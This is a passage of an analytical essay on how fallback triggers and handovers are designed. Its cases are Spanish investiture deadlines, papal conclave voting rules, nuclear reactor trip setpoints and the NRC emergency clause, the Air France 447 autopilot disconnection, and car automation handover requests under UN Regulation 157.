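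In 2016 parliament amended the fallback, but only to cut the wait for elections after an automatic dissolution from 54 days to 47. In 2023, El Cronista's *Fracasa la investidura de Feijóo* noted that there was still no limit on the time between an election and the choice of a prime minister. That year the countdown to dissolution started on 27 September, when the conservative leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, lost the first vote on his candidacy.

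### The prospect of a third election

The two deadlines in 2016 had very different effects. After Sánchez lost the vote in March, Congress did not vote on another candidate before the two months ran out. In October, two days before the second deadline, 68 of the 85 Socialist members abstained and let Rajoy govern, although their party had opposed him all year. Revenga Sánchez attributes the change to the Socialists' wish to avoid a third election within twelve months.

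This is fairly good evidence that a fallback can change behaviour before it applies, because the Socialists still disliked Rajoy's programme and Congress was no less divided than in August. But the Socialists were under other pressures besides the deadline. They had just done badly in regional elections in Galicia and the Basque Country, and Sánchez had resigned as leader after a stormy party meeting. The party's interim leadership decided to abstain.

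Some parties also had more reason than others to fear another vote. The People's Party had gained 14 seats in the June election, while the Socialists had lost five. A deadline puts pressure mainly on those who expect to do worse once it passes, since the others lose little by waiting and may prefer it.

### The papal conclave

John Paul II's *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996) sets the rules for a conclave, the meeting at which cardinals elect a pope. The winner needs two-thirds of the votes of the cardinals present, which is 80 votes when 120 are present. If the number present does not divide evenly by three, the winner needs one additional vote.

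The cardinals may hold one ballot on the first afternoon and then hold four a day. If three full days of voting bring no result, they pause for up to a day to pray and talk. They then hold three series of seven ballots, with a pause after the first and second series. The whole sequence takes about twelve days and has 33 ballots, or 34 if they vote on the first afternoon.

Under the 1996 text, the trigger was the failure of all these ballots. The camerlengo, the cardinal who administers the Church between popes, would then ask the electors how to proceed, and they would decide by absolute majority. They could let an absolute majority, rather than two-thirds, elect the pope, or they could hold a run-off between the two leading names from the previous ballot, which also required only an absolute majority.

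Suppose 61 of the 120 cardinals support candidate A from the first ballot and the other 59 support candidate B. A's supporters need 19 more votes to win an ordinary ballot. They could look for a compromise or keep voting for A for twelve days, until the fallback applies. The 61 could then choose election by absolute majority and elect A, and the other 59 could not stop them.

Both sides can work this out on the first day. A's supporters have little reason to compromise, because in effect they need only 61 votes instead of 80 if they are willing to wait. B's supporters may decide to give way early rather than lose later. The fallback could then determine the result of the fifth ballot without being used.

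According to a decree from the Holy See (2007), many people of authority had petitioned John Paul II to restore the traditional two-thirds requirement. His successor, Benedict XVI, did so on 11 June 2007. Benedict kept the ballot timetable but replaced the fallback. After the last series fails, the cardinals spend a day in prayer, reflection and discussion, and then vote only on the two candidates who received the most votes in the previous ballot. The winner still needs a two-thirds majority, and the two candidates may not vote.

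| With 120 cardinals present | 1996 fallback | 2007 fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to win | 61 | 80 |
| Cardinals who can vote | 120 | 118 |
| Votes A has without winning anyone over | 61 | 60 |
| Further votes A needs | 0 | 20 |
| Smallest group that can block A | 60 | 39 |

The table assumes that both finalists are among the 120. The decree refers to the cardinals present, so a two-thirds majority is 80 votes. If only the 118 who can vote were counted, it would be 79. With either threshold, A's supporters gain nothing by waiting, and A loses his own vote.

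The 2007 rule may still affect earlier ballots, but in a different way. A third candidate acceptable to both sides is no longer eligible once the run-off begins, so cardinals who want a compromise have to find one before then. But the run-off may never end, because the decree provides no further fallback if 39 cardinals refuse to support A and B cannot reach 80 either. The 1996 rule could hardly deadlock in this way, because a run-off between two names would produce a majority unless the vote was tied or some cardinals spoiled their ballots.

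### What the conclaves can show

The evidence for this argument about incentives is thin so far. When the 1996 rules came out, Religion News Service (1996) reported that the change could affect the next conclave. That conclave, in 2005, was the only one held while the absolute-majority fallback was in force. It ended on its second day, as did the conclaves of 2013 and 2025 under the two-thirds rule. The Vatican's timetable allows at most five ballots by the end of the second day, far fewer than 33.

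The 2005 conclave may have been short because the cardinals quickly agreed on a candidate they liked, or because a minority expected to lose eventually and gave way. Its length fits both explanations equally well. The conclaves of 2013 and 2025 were also short, which suggests that cardinals can reach a decision quickly without the prospect of a lower threshold, but three elections with different candidates are too few to compare the rules.

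The 1996 text also gives a reason to doubt that a bloc would form. It forbids cardinals, on pain of excommunication, to make any pact that obliges them to vote for or against someone, and each elector swears that he is choosing the man he thinks should be elected. But A's 61 supporters could keep voting for him without a pact if each sincerely believed he was the best choice.

Ballot-by-ballot figures could show whether a leading candidate's opponents gave way once he passed half the votes, but the cardinals must keep the voting secret and hand over their notes for burning. The camerlengo's record of the result at each session is kept in an archive, in a sealed envelope that nobody may open without the pope's explicit permission.

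## Nuclear reactors: listed shutdown conditions and a general emergency clause

A nuclear reactor in trouble may have to shut down within seconds, so American reactors have equipment that shuts them down automatically when a measurement crosses any of a list of fixed limits. The people who run the plant also work under detailed written limits. Since 1983, a short, open-ended clause has allowed them to depart from those written limits in an emergency.

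### Setpoints and margins

A power reactor produces heat through a chain reaction in its fuel. To stop it, the protection system inserts control rods into the core to absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction. This shutdown, called a *trip*, is the fallback from normal operation and needs no one's approval.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and sets the framework for these triggers in section 50.36 of its regulations. An NRC guide defines a *safety limit* as a limit on an important quantity that protects the physical barriers holding in radioactive material. The automatic equipment has its own settings, or *setpoints*, and according to the NRC's *Limiting safety system settings*, it must correct the situation before the reactor exceeds a safety limit.

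The shutdown conditions cover quantities including temperature, pressure, coolant flow and power. In NRC specifications for one design, the setpoints are meant to keep the fuel from melting and to prevent a continuous film of steam from forming on a fuel rod. Small bubbles carry heat away from the rod, but a continuous film insulates it and makes its temperature jump. The specifications require at least a 95 per cent probability, at a 95 per cent confidence level, that no such film forms on the hottest rod.

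Each setpoint includes a margin for imperfect instruments. According to an unofficial copy of the Salem plant's specifications, *ts 2 0 safety limits*, the margin covers calibration tolerances, measurement uncertainty, drift and errors caused by harsh conditions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor runs at 155 bar (a bar is roughly atmospheric pressure) and has a safety limit of 190. Pressure keeps rising for a moment after a trip begins, and calculations show that a trip starting at 170 bar would keep it below 190. The instruments may read up to 3 bar too low, so the highest acceptable setting is 167. They may also drift by 1 bar between tests, so technicians set the trip at 166. At the next test, a channel still counts as working if its setting has drifted no higher than 167. A setting of 160 would give more protection, but harmless fluctuations would shut the reactor down more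 often.

If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, it must shut down. Under federal regulations (eCFR), it may not restart until the NRC authorizes it.

The *technical specifications*, the detailed operating limits attached to a plant's licence, also list triggers for staff, often with a time limit. Some concern the accumulators, tanks of water under nitrogen pressure that empty into the reactor if its pressure falls. In an example from the NRC guidelines on reporting, one tank contains the wrong concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons. Staff have 72 hours to correct it and, if they fail, another six to take the reactor out of operation. If two or more tanks are out of order, they have seven hours in all. A plant that finds one tank had the wrong concentration for 80 hours has broken the rule, even if nobody knew at the time.

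### Voting among channels

If a reactor relied on a single sensor, a fault in it could cause an unnecessary shutdown or prevent a necessary one. Plants therefore measure each important quantity through several *channels*, each with its own instruments, and shut the reactor down when enough channels show that the quantity has passed its limit. One plant's NRC specifications describe a protection system with four channels.

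Suppose that at least two of the four channels must signal a trip before the reactor shuts down, and that each channel errs independently at a rate of 1 per cent, a figure invented for illustration. Each channel then has a 1 per cent chance of signalling a trip when the reactor is safe, and a 1 per cent chance of failing to signal one when the reactor is in danger.

A false trigger now happens only if at least two channels err. There are six pairs of channels, and the chance that a given pair errs while the other two work is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99. Multiplying by six and adding the small chance of three or four errors gives about 0.06 per cent.

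Any two of the four channels can trip the reactor, so a trigger is missed only if at least three fail. Exactly three can fail in four ways, each with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99. Adding the much smaller probability that all four fail gives a total of about 0.0004 per cent. Other voting rules change the balance between missed and false trips.

| Channels that must call for a trip | False shutdown | Missed shutdown |
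|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of four | 3.9% | 0.000001% |
| Any two of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| Any three of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
| All four | 0.000001% | 3.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-four voting makes both false and missed shutdowns much rarer than they are with a single channel, whereas moving a threshold cannot reduce both. It also makes a missed shutdown about 150 times less likely than a false one, which is the safer balance. Requiring three votes would reverse that ratio, making missed shutdowns the more likely error.

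Spare channels also make testing easier. If technicians disconnect one of four, the system can continue with two-out-of-three voting. They could instead leave the disconnected channel signalling a trip, so that one more vote is enough to shut down the reactor. This lowers the chance of a missed shutdown to 0.0001 per cent but raises the chance of a false one to about 3 per cent. The specifications in *ts 3 4 3 instrumentation* require two of three channels for some measurements, including high water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the reactor's pressure.

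Nuclear plants report false shutdowns to the NRC as well as real ones. For many false activations of safety equipment, a plant may telephone instead of writing a report. Under the rule in the eCFR, however, a false shutdown that occurs while the chain reaction is sustaining itself requires a written report.

### When channels fail together

The calculation multiplies the channels' error rates, which is valid only if the channels fail independently. But four identical sensors may share a design flaw or a power supply, or a technician may have calibrated them all with the same faulty instrument.

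Suppose that one in twenty of a channel's failures comes from a cause that disables all four channels at once. The chance of a shared failure is then one-twentieth of 1 per cent, or 0.05 per cent. This is more than a hundred times the 0.0004 per cent calculated earlier, although each channel is as reliable as before. A fifth identical channel would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too.

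In another example from the NRC guidelines, a shared cause can indirectly disable more than one pump. A plant loses its outside electricity supply, which cuts off the compressed air that controls certain valves. The valves open fully, and in some accidents so much water would flow through them that the electric pumps supplying the steam generators would overload and stop. A pump driven by a steam turbine would keep working, so a backup of a different kind gives protection that another identical pump would not.

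Plants must report any single cause that disables two independent channels in one system, or one in each of several systems. Test results can point to such a cause. When a test finds one safety valve opening at the wrong pressure, the NRC normally assumes the fault arose at the time of the test. Similar faults in several valves suggest the problem developed while the reactor was running.

Operators can also trip the reactor by hand. They may notice something the sensors miss, and they are unlikely to make the same error as a miscalibrated sensor, but they rely on some of the same instruments.

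### The gap after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The automatic shutdown had stopped the chain reaction within seconds, but fuel continues to give off heat afterwards, and staff have to keep it cool. They follow specifications and procedures based on accidents that designers and regulators have already analysed.

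The accident revealed a case that nobody had foreseen during licensing. As an accumulator empties, the nitrogen behind the water can enter the reactor and interfere with cooling. Staff might therefore need to close off the accumulators while the reactor was still at substantial pressure, which the technical specifications prohibited.

At the time, staff could not lawfully override such a prohibition. Denton (1982), the NRC's head of reactor regulation, told a House subcommittee that the rules did not permit departures from a licence under any conditions. The proposed rule he enclosed described licensees as "understandably reluctant" to break their licences, even when complying could prevent them from protecting the public.

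The proposal gave other examples of how a list can fail. Two accidents might happen together and call for conflicting procedures, or an accident might take a different course from the one its procedure was written for. A routine test that fell due during an emergency could distract the crew or put needed equipment out of use.

Adding the accumulator case to the specifications would have solved only that problem. An NRC review group had recommended a firm policy on how licences apply in emergencies, and the Commission proposed a general clause. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records the commissioners' unanimous approval in July 1982. The Professional Reactor Operator Society wrote that operators across the country had said such a rule was needed, and a New York local of the Utility Workers Union also supported it. The final rule followed in April 1983.

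### What the clause allows

The emergency clause, section 50.54(x) of the regulations, allows a plant to take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications in an emergency. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no "immediately apparent" action within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection.

The second condition depends on what the crew can see at the time. If an engineer later discovers a lawful alternative, that doesn't show that the crew misused the clause. But a crew that already knows of an adequate lawful option has to take it, even if breaking the rule would be easier.

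Suppose a crew faces the accumulator problem and the specifications still prohibit closing the tanks. The water is nearly gone, and the crew can see no permitted way to keep the nitrogen out. The NRC could not amend the licence in time, so the clause applies. If the tanks would not empty until the following week, the plant could request an amendment, and the clause would not apply.

A specification may require a plant to shut down even when doing so has no safety benefit. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* provides a separate procedure for such cases, in which the NRC may decide not to enforce the requirement. Plants therefore have less reason to describe a costly shutdown as an emergency.

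### Who may use it

Section 50.54(y) requires a licensed senior operator, at minimum, to approve every departure, whoever carries it out. The 1982 draft required only licensed operators to get a senior operator's agreement and did not mention other staff. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to make the decision because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications.

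The review group had wanted the most senior plant and NRC staff available to agree beforehand. The Commission decided not to require agreement from NRC staff because that would have shifted responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, and because the NRC employee on site might not have been qualified to judge.

Plant managers can still take the decision away from the senior operator. The NRC's draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that in an emergency the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. They need not hold an operator's licence or get the agreement of anyone who does. The NRC wrote the notice after people in the industry questioned a template for security plans that required the highest-ranking official to get a senior operator's approval. This reading gives a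 clear chain of command but fits poorly with Gilinsky's reason for requiring a senior operator, because a manager may know less about the specifications than the operator.

Part 53, a separate set of reactor regulations in the eCFR, has a related clause that allows departures in national security emergencies under a similar two-part test. The clause gives part of the judgement to somebody outside the plant, because the national command authority, acting through the NRC, designates the objectives that make the action necessary.

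### Whether it excuses rule-breaking

Staff could abuse the clause by breaking a rule for convenience and later claiming that they were protecting the public. The clause does not define "emergency", and a crew can use it without declaring any of the NRC's four emergency classes, which range from an unusual event to a general emergency. The Commission admitted in 1982 that its proposal gave plants little guidance on when to depart from the rules, and gave its own staff no standards for deciding when to punish plants for doing so.

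During the Three Mile Island accident, emergency pumps started automatically, but operators cut back their flow because a misleading reading suggested that the reactor had too much water. Critics of a general emergency clause can also argue that giving people more discretion allows more mistakes like this.

When an Illinois resident asked the NRC to cancel the clause, Denton (1984) replied that a plant could not invoke it at will. He pointed to the conditions in the clause, the need for a senior operator's approval and the duty to notify the NRC immediately. He added that a plant could no longer excuse a failure to act responsibly by claiming that its licence had prevented it from acting.

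The duty to report is probably the best protection against invented emergencies, because anyone who first mentions an emergency months later, when an inspector finds the violation, will have to explain why nobody reported it at the time. The 1982 proposal required a telephone call before the action if time allowed, and otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. Plants must also send a written report, which is due within 60 days according to NRC guidance.

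The NRC then reviews whether the crew had to act at once. In 1982 the Commission said it might sometimes disagree with a crew's judgement but would punish only a departure that was unreasonable in the circumstances. Commissioner Thomas Roberts separately urged it to consider those circumstances carefully. If reviewers are too strict, operators may again hesitate to break a rule when they need to, which would be a missed trigger. The written conditions will do little to prevent false triggers if reviewers are too lenient.

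The NRC could have made the trigger easier to check by requiring a declared general emergency, the most serious class, but a crew may need to depart from a rule to stop an accident from getting that far. It could also have kept the absolute prohibition and forgiven justified violations afterwards, but operators would then have had to break the law and hope for leniency. The NRC proposed the clause because operators were reluctant to do that.

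The clause is much better designed than the 1845 election provision, although both depend on an undefined word. A legislature that declared an election a failure could have chosen the winner itself, but a senior operator who declares an emergency gains only permission for a specific action and has to justify it to a regulator that took no part in the decision.

There is much less evidence on how the clause works in practice. The accumulator problem led to the clause, so it is not an example of its use. Denton's 1984 letter cites no case in which the clause had helped. The NRC guidelines give no example of an emergency departure, though they give detailed examples for the reporting duties listed just before and after it. According to the guidelines, such a departure should be apparent when it happens, unlike a faulty part, which may go unnoticed for months. The reports should therefore make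 it possible to count how often plants have used the clause. Judging whether they used it well would require comparing each report with the lawful options the crew had at the time. The reports would still not cover crews who followed the rules when they should have broken them.

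## Air France 447: an autopilot that disconnected as designed

A reactor is usually safer shut down than running, so its protection system can act without waiting for anyone. But an airliner in cruise has to keep flying, so when its autopilot disconnects, the fallback is a handover to the pilots, who must control the aircraft from that moment.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals apparently disrupted its airspeed measurements. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers had intended. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the Airbus A330 hit the sea, and all 228 people on board died. The fullest account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

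### How the computers check airspeed

An airliner measures its speed with *Pitot probes*, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, each feeding a separate speed calculation. Heaters normally keep them free of ice, but at high altitude ice crystals can enter a probe faster than it can melt and drain them. The measured pressure then drops, and so does the indicated speed, although the aircraft has not slowed down. The blockage generally clears within a minute or two.

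The flight control computers work from the median of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and use the average of the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject them as well.

Suppose the three probes give 274, 275 and 276 knots, and ice cuts the last reading to 100. The median only moves from 275 to 274, and the computers reject the false reading. If ice instead cuts two readings at once, to 95 and 100, the median becomes 100 and the only correct reading is the outlier. Voting among airspeed sensors, like voting among reactor channels, can fail when one cause affects several of them. The A330 therefore has a further check, which reacts if the median falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

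Two other computers run the autopilot, the *autothrust* (which controls engine power) and the *flight directors* (bars on the pilots' displays that show how to steer). These computers do their own comparison of the speed sources, and if fewer than two sources pass, all three functions stop. The A330's triggers are therefore listed, and no pilot has to judge whether they apply.

### Normal, alternate and direct law

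On an A330, computers convert movements of the pilot's sidestick into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A *control law* is a set of rules for this conversion. One of these, *normal law*, also keeps the aircraft within limits of speed, pitch, bank and angle of attack.

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Lift increases with this angle up to a point, beyond which lift decreases and the wing *stalls*. A pilot recovers by lowering the nose. In normal law the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but in the other laws the pilot gets only a warning.

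| Control law | Moving the stick forwards or back | Moving the stick sideways | Stall protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets how sharply the flight path curves up or down | Sets the rate of roll | Computers limit the angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | As in normal law | As in normal law | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | As in normal law | Moves the roll surfaces directly | Warning only |
| Direct | Moves the pitch surfaces directly | Moves the roll surfaces directly | Warning only |

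The computers leave normal law when they detect certain faults in the flight control system. If they reject the airspeeds, or the median airspeed falls too fast, they switch to alternate 2 law. Iced probes can therefore disconnect the autopilot, remove the protection against stalling and change how the aircraft responds to the stick, all within a few seconds.

### From disconnection to stall

The captain had left the cockpit to rest eight minutes earlier. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, was flying, while a more experienced co-pilot in the left-hand seat monitored. They expected turbulence and had slowed down slightly.

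| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, and the right-hand pilot takes control and raises the nose |
| 02:10:16 | 11 s | The left-hand pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 02:10:36 | 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 02:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 02:11:06 | 1 min | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
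| 02:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops within seconds |
| About 02:12:17 | 2 min 12 s | The right-hand pilot lowers the nose, and the warning resumes |
| 02:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The pilot moved the stick rapidly from side to side, nearly from stop to stop, and also pulled back. In ten seconds the nose rose from its cruise angle of about 2.5 degrees above the horizon to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000 and lost speed. The pilot's colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The pilot lowered the nose for a while, but when the stall warning began he applied full thrust and pulled back again. Within a minute the angle of attack had risen from 6 degrees to more than 40, and the aircraft was falling at 10,000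 feet a minute.

BEA simulated the first 54 seconds with nobody touching the controls. In the simulation, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. So the disconnection itself left the pilots some time, and the pilot's inputs caused the climb.

Disconnecting the autopilot was also correct, because an autopilot that acts on a false speed can cause a crash. In 1996, a blocked probe on a Birgenair Boeing 757 gave a falsely high speed reading. The autopilot raised the nose and the automatic throttle reduced power, which would have been correct if the aircraft had really been flying too fast. The 757 lost speed and crashed into the sea.

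### A handover without a diagnosis

The pilots of flight 447 had to work out for themselves what had happened. The autopilot's disconnection alarm sounded, and a central screen displayed a list of messages, which the monitoring pilot read out in no clear order. He mentioned the loss of autothrust and the switch to alternate law, which were consequences of the icing. He had already noticed the loss of the airspeed readings, but neither pilot connected it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

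Pilots memorize the first few actions of that procedure so that they can stabilize the aircraft before they understand the fault. They switch off the automatic systems and set a standard thrust and a standard pitch, which is about 5 degrees at cruising altitude.

The trigger for these actions was open-ended. Airbus told crews to perform them if the fault affected the safety of the flight. Air France told crews to perform them if they doubted a speed indication and it "dangerously affected" the conduct of the flight. The autopilot had disconnected based on exact limits, but the crew then had to interpret a general standard within seconds. Another weakness of Air France's version was that it did not remind crews to switch off the automatic systems if they decided the flight was not in danger.

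This mattered because the flight directors came back automatically whenever two airspeed readings agreed for about a second. For ten seconds before the continuous stall warning, their steering bars were set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. The bars later reappeared, set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and stayed on for most of the warning. Nobody can be sure that the pilot followed them. The altitude display may also have encouraged his first pull on the stick, because a blocked probe lowers the indicated altitude by about 300 feet on two of the three systems.

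The co-pilot said "I have the controls" almost at once, but he did not understand the situation he had taken over. Measured takeover times, which the next section gives for drivers, would not have shown this problem.

His training had prepared him for a different situation. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous fifteen months, but the exercise was set shortly after take-off. The simulated aircraft stayed in normal law and no alarm sounded. Air France pilots told BEA that the exercise caused little or no surprise because they knew what was coming.

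### The stall warning that stopped

The A330 does not show pilots the angle of attack, so the stall warning was their most direct evidence that the angle was too high. The warning sounds when the highest valid reading from three sensors passes a threshold. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat every angle-of-attack reading as invalid and the warning cannot sound. This rule is meant to prevent false alarms, such as those from sensors with too little airflow to work properly.

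Flight 447 met this condition while it was deep in a stall. The aircraft was falling so steeply that the air reached the forward-facing probes at a large angle, and the measured speeds fell below the limit. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the angle of attack was far higher than when the warning had started.

About half a minute later the pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning resumed. From the cockpit, it could seem that lowering the nose had caused the stall. The warning restarted ten times in all, but two of the restarts coincided with a pull on the stick.

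False airspeeds had also interfered with the stall warning earlier. The warning sounds above a threshold angle of attack, which falls from about 10 degrees at low speed to much less in cruise. It sounded briefly twice in the first seconds after the autopilot disconnected. BEA calculates that it should have lasted longer, but probably stopped because all three probes had iced up and the computers were using the low-speed threshold.

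A validity condition should depend on why the reading is invalid. A speed reading below 60 knots is normal on a runway, where the stall warning should stay silent, but at 35,000 feet it means that either the probes have failed or the aircraft is in serious trouble. An alarm that has started could continue until a valid reading shows that the danger has passed, but a sensor failure could then prolong a false alarm. A separate message that the stall warning is unavailable would avoid this, but would give a busy crew one more thing to read.

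The pilots never mentioned the stall warning, even during the 54 seconds when it worked. The BEA cites research showing that people under a heavy workload may fail to take in an alarm, especially if it conflicts with what they see. The pilots also had reason to distrust the warning. An Airbus bulletin from 2004 listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of false speed or altitude data. However, an Air France training booklet listed the warning as an aid in the same situation.

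### Crews that had the same failure and survived

BEA compared the accident with thirteen earlier cases in which A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and the stall warning sounded in nine. One aircraft had invalid speeds continuously for three minutes and twenty seconds, far longer than any display on flight 447 showed them before the stall. Yet every crew kept control and was later able to use the autopilot again.

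Most of the thirteen crews kept a normal cruising attitude or descended. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about a thousand feet. The investigators found no sign that any of the crews had performed the memorized actions in the procedure, and four had not recognized the problem as unreliable airspeed.

A separate case in 2003 more closely resembled the accident. Both pilots of an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled back on their sticks when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. Each time, the crew pushed the nose down firmly, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its initial altitude.

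The comparison weakens the case against the trigger, since other crews survived the same disconnection many times. Flight 447's crew were ordinary in not using the procedure, but not in their prolonged climb or their lack of response to the stall warning. The comparison is less reassuring about the training, because none of the thirteen crews used the procedure, so it was not what kept them safe.

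Thirteen good outcomes also do not prove the handover was safe enough. Airbus knew of nine such incidents on its A330s and A340s in 2008. If crews coped 98 per cent of the time, a figure invented for illustration, nine incidents a year would still lead to an accident every five or six years. The true rate is unknown, partly because crews did not report every incident. After the accident, Air France searched its flight data and found six incidents that nobody had described in a safety report.

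Airbus and the regulators had nevertheless treated the incidents as tolerable. Airbus rated a sudden loss of several airspeeds as "major", below "critical" and "catastrophic", because it assumed crews were trained in the procedure. It reviewed sixteen incidents between 2005 and early 2009 and concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed. It therefore kept the rating, which did not require it to notify the regulator. Checking that the systems worked as designed could confirm that the trigger had worked, but not that crews were using the procedure on which the rating depended.

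### Probes, training and design

Probe icing was a known problem. In 2001 the French regulator ordered airlines to replace the A330's original probes. One of the two permitted replacements was the Thales model that Air France was using when its own incidents began in May 2008. The airline asked Airbus for a solution that autumn. Airbus first replied that a newer Thales probe was unlikely to perform better in ice crystals. In April 2009 it reported that the newer probe appeared significantly better.

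According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, work to fit new probes began on 30 May, two days before the accident. In March, the European regulator, EASA, had decided not to make the change compulsory. Better probes make the trigger fire less often, but BEA notes that no wind tunnel can reproduce all the conditions a crew may meet. Airlines therefore still need a handover that works.

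The BEA made 41 recommendations on subjects including pilot training, flight simulators, cockpit design and the relief of captains. Air France changed its equipment and crew training after the accident. An international working group on loss of control, already active when the report came out, wanted training to include real surprise and to continue throughout a pilot's career. This was difficult because simulators had no flight data for an aircraft already deep in a stall, so pilots could practise avoiding a stall but not recovering from a fully developed one.

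EASA was also working on rules that would set compulsory minimum training as part of certifying each new aircraft type. This would address the weakness in the "major" rating, because manufacturers could no longer rely on training that airlines were free to design differently.

Another approach is to keep some automation working while the airspeed is unreliable. The A330 measures its attitude with inertial sensors, which do not depend on the probes. A simple automatic mode could hold the pitch and thrust that pilots are supposed to set from memory under the procedure, and display a message that the speeds are unreliable. Even one minute in this mode would have helped on flight 447, because all three displays agreed again within that time.

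Such a mode could not safely return to normal just because two speeds matched. In two of the thirteen earlier cases, the autopilot came back on while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. BEA warns that an autopilot in that state may make control movements that do not suit the aircraft's real speed. A design that carries on automatically needs an airspeed check that ice cannot affect, or it risks repeating the Birgenair accident.

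### The French trials

A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter in 2023. The judge found several acts of negligence but ruled that "a probable causal link" was not enough for a conviction, according to Jowhar's *Air France and Airbus acquitted by French court in 2009 Rio-Paris crash*.

The appeal in late 2025 was a completely new trial. Republic World's *Paris Appeals Court Finds Airbus, Air France Guilty of Corporate Manslaughter* explains that prosecutors had to prove both that the companies were negligent and that this caused the crash. They concentrated on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier incidents.

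On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, saying that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

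The earlier incidents support the idea of a causal chain because they had shown for years that crews struggled to diagnose this failure. They are harder to reconcile with the word "solely", since other crews with similar aircraft and warnings did not stall. Both companies have denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reported that Airbus said after the verdict it would appeal to France's highest court. That appeal would deal with points of law rather than what happened in the cockpit.

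## Cars that hand the driving back to a person

The autopilot on flight 447 stopped flying as soon as its computers rejected the airspeeds. Cars with *conditional automation*, or Level 3 automation, also depend on a person to take over, but they have to keep driving while they wait. The car does all the driving for a time, and the person behind the wheel can attend to something else as long as they stay ready to resume.

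A car may drive itself only within its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains detailed rules for what happens when the car reaches the edge of that domain. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways for long periods without input from the driver. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

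### Conditions for switching on

A driver can switch the system on only if they are in the seat, belted and available to take over. The car's self-check must have found no relevant fault, and its data recorder must be working. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The "environmental and infrastructural conditions" must also allow the system to operate.

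If any of these starting conditions stops holding, the car must immediately ask the driver to take over, unless the regulation provides otherwise. The starting conditions therefore serve as a reversed list of handover triggers, like the list for Britain's passport gates.

It is easy to check whether a seat belt is fastened, but deciding whether the weather "allows" automated driving takes judgement. The manufacturer makes that judgement in advance. It must declare the types of situation in which the car will ask for a handover, and an independent testing body assesses the declaration before the car goes on sale. Engineers therefore have time to work out what the general standard means, and the software applies their interpretation on the road.

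### What makes the car ask

The regulation calls the car's request a *transition demand*. One cause is a *planned event*, which is an event known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit on the car's route. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds.

An *unplanned event* is one that could not have been known about beforehand, although designers should expect such events. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car must make the demand as soon as it detects the event. It must also make the demand immediately if a failure prevents the system from meeting the regulation, or if the driver presses firmly on the brake or accelerator.

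The car must also watch the driver. It makes a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The driver counts as available only if they have shown at least two separate signs of being available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car makes a transition demand.

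If a driver loses consciousness at 130 km/h just after the car has registered both signs, 30 seconds may pass before the car treats the driver as unavailable. The warning can last another 15 seconds, and the demand then runs for at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop. By then it may have travelled almost two kilometres.

When the driver seems to be absent, the car demands that they take over. This gives an inattentive driver a chance to return, and if nobody does, the car stops. It therefore can't continue for long without someone ready to take over, even when it is driving well.

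### An open list inside a closed domain

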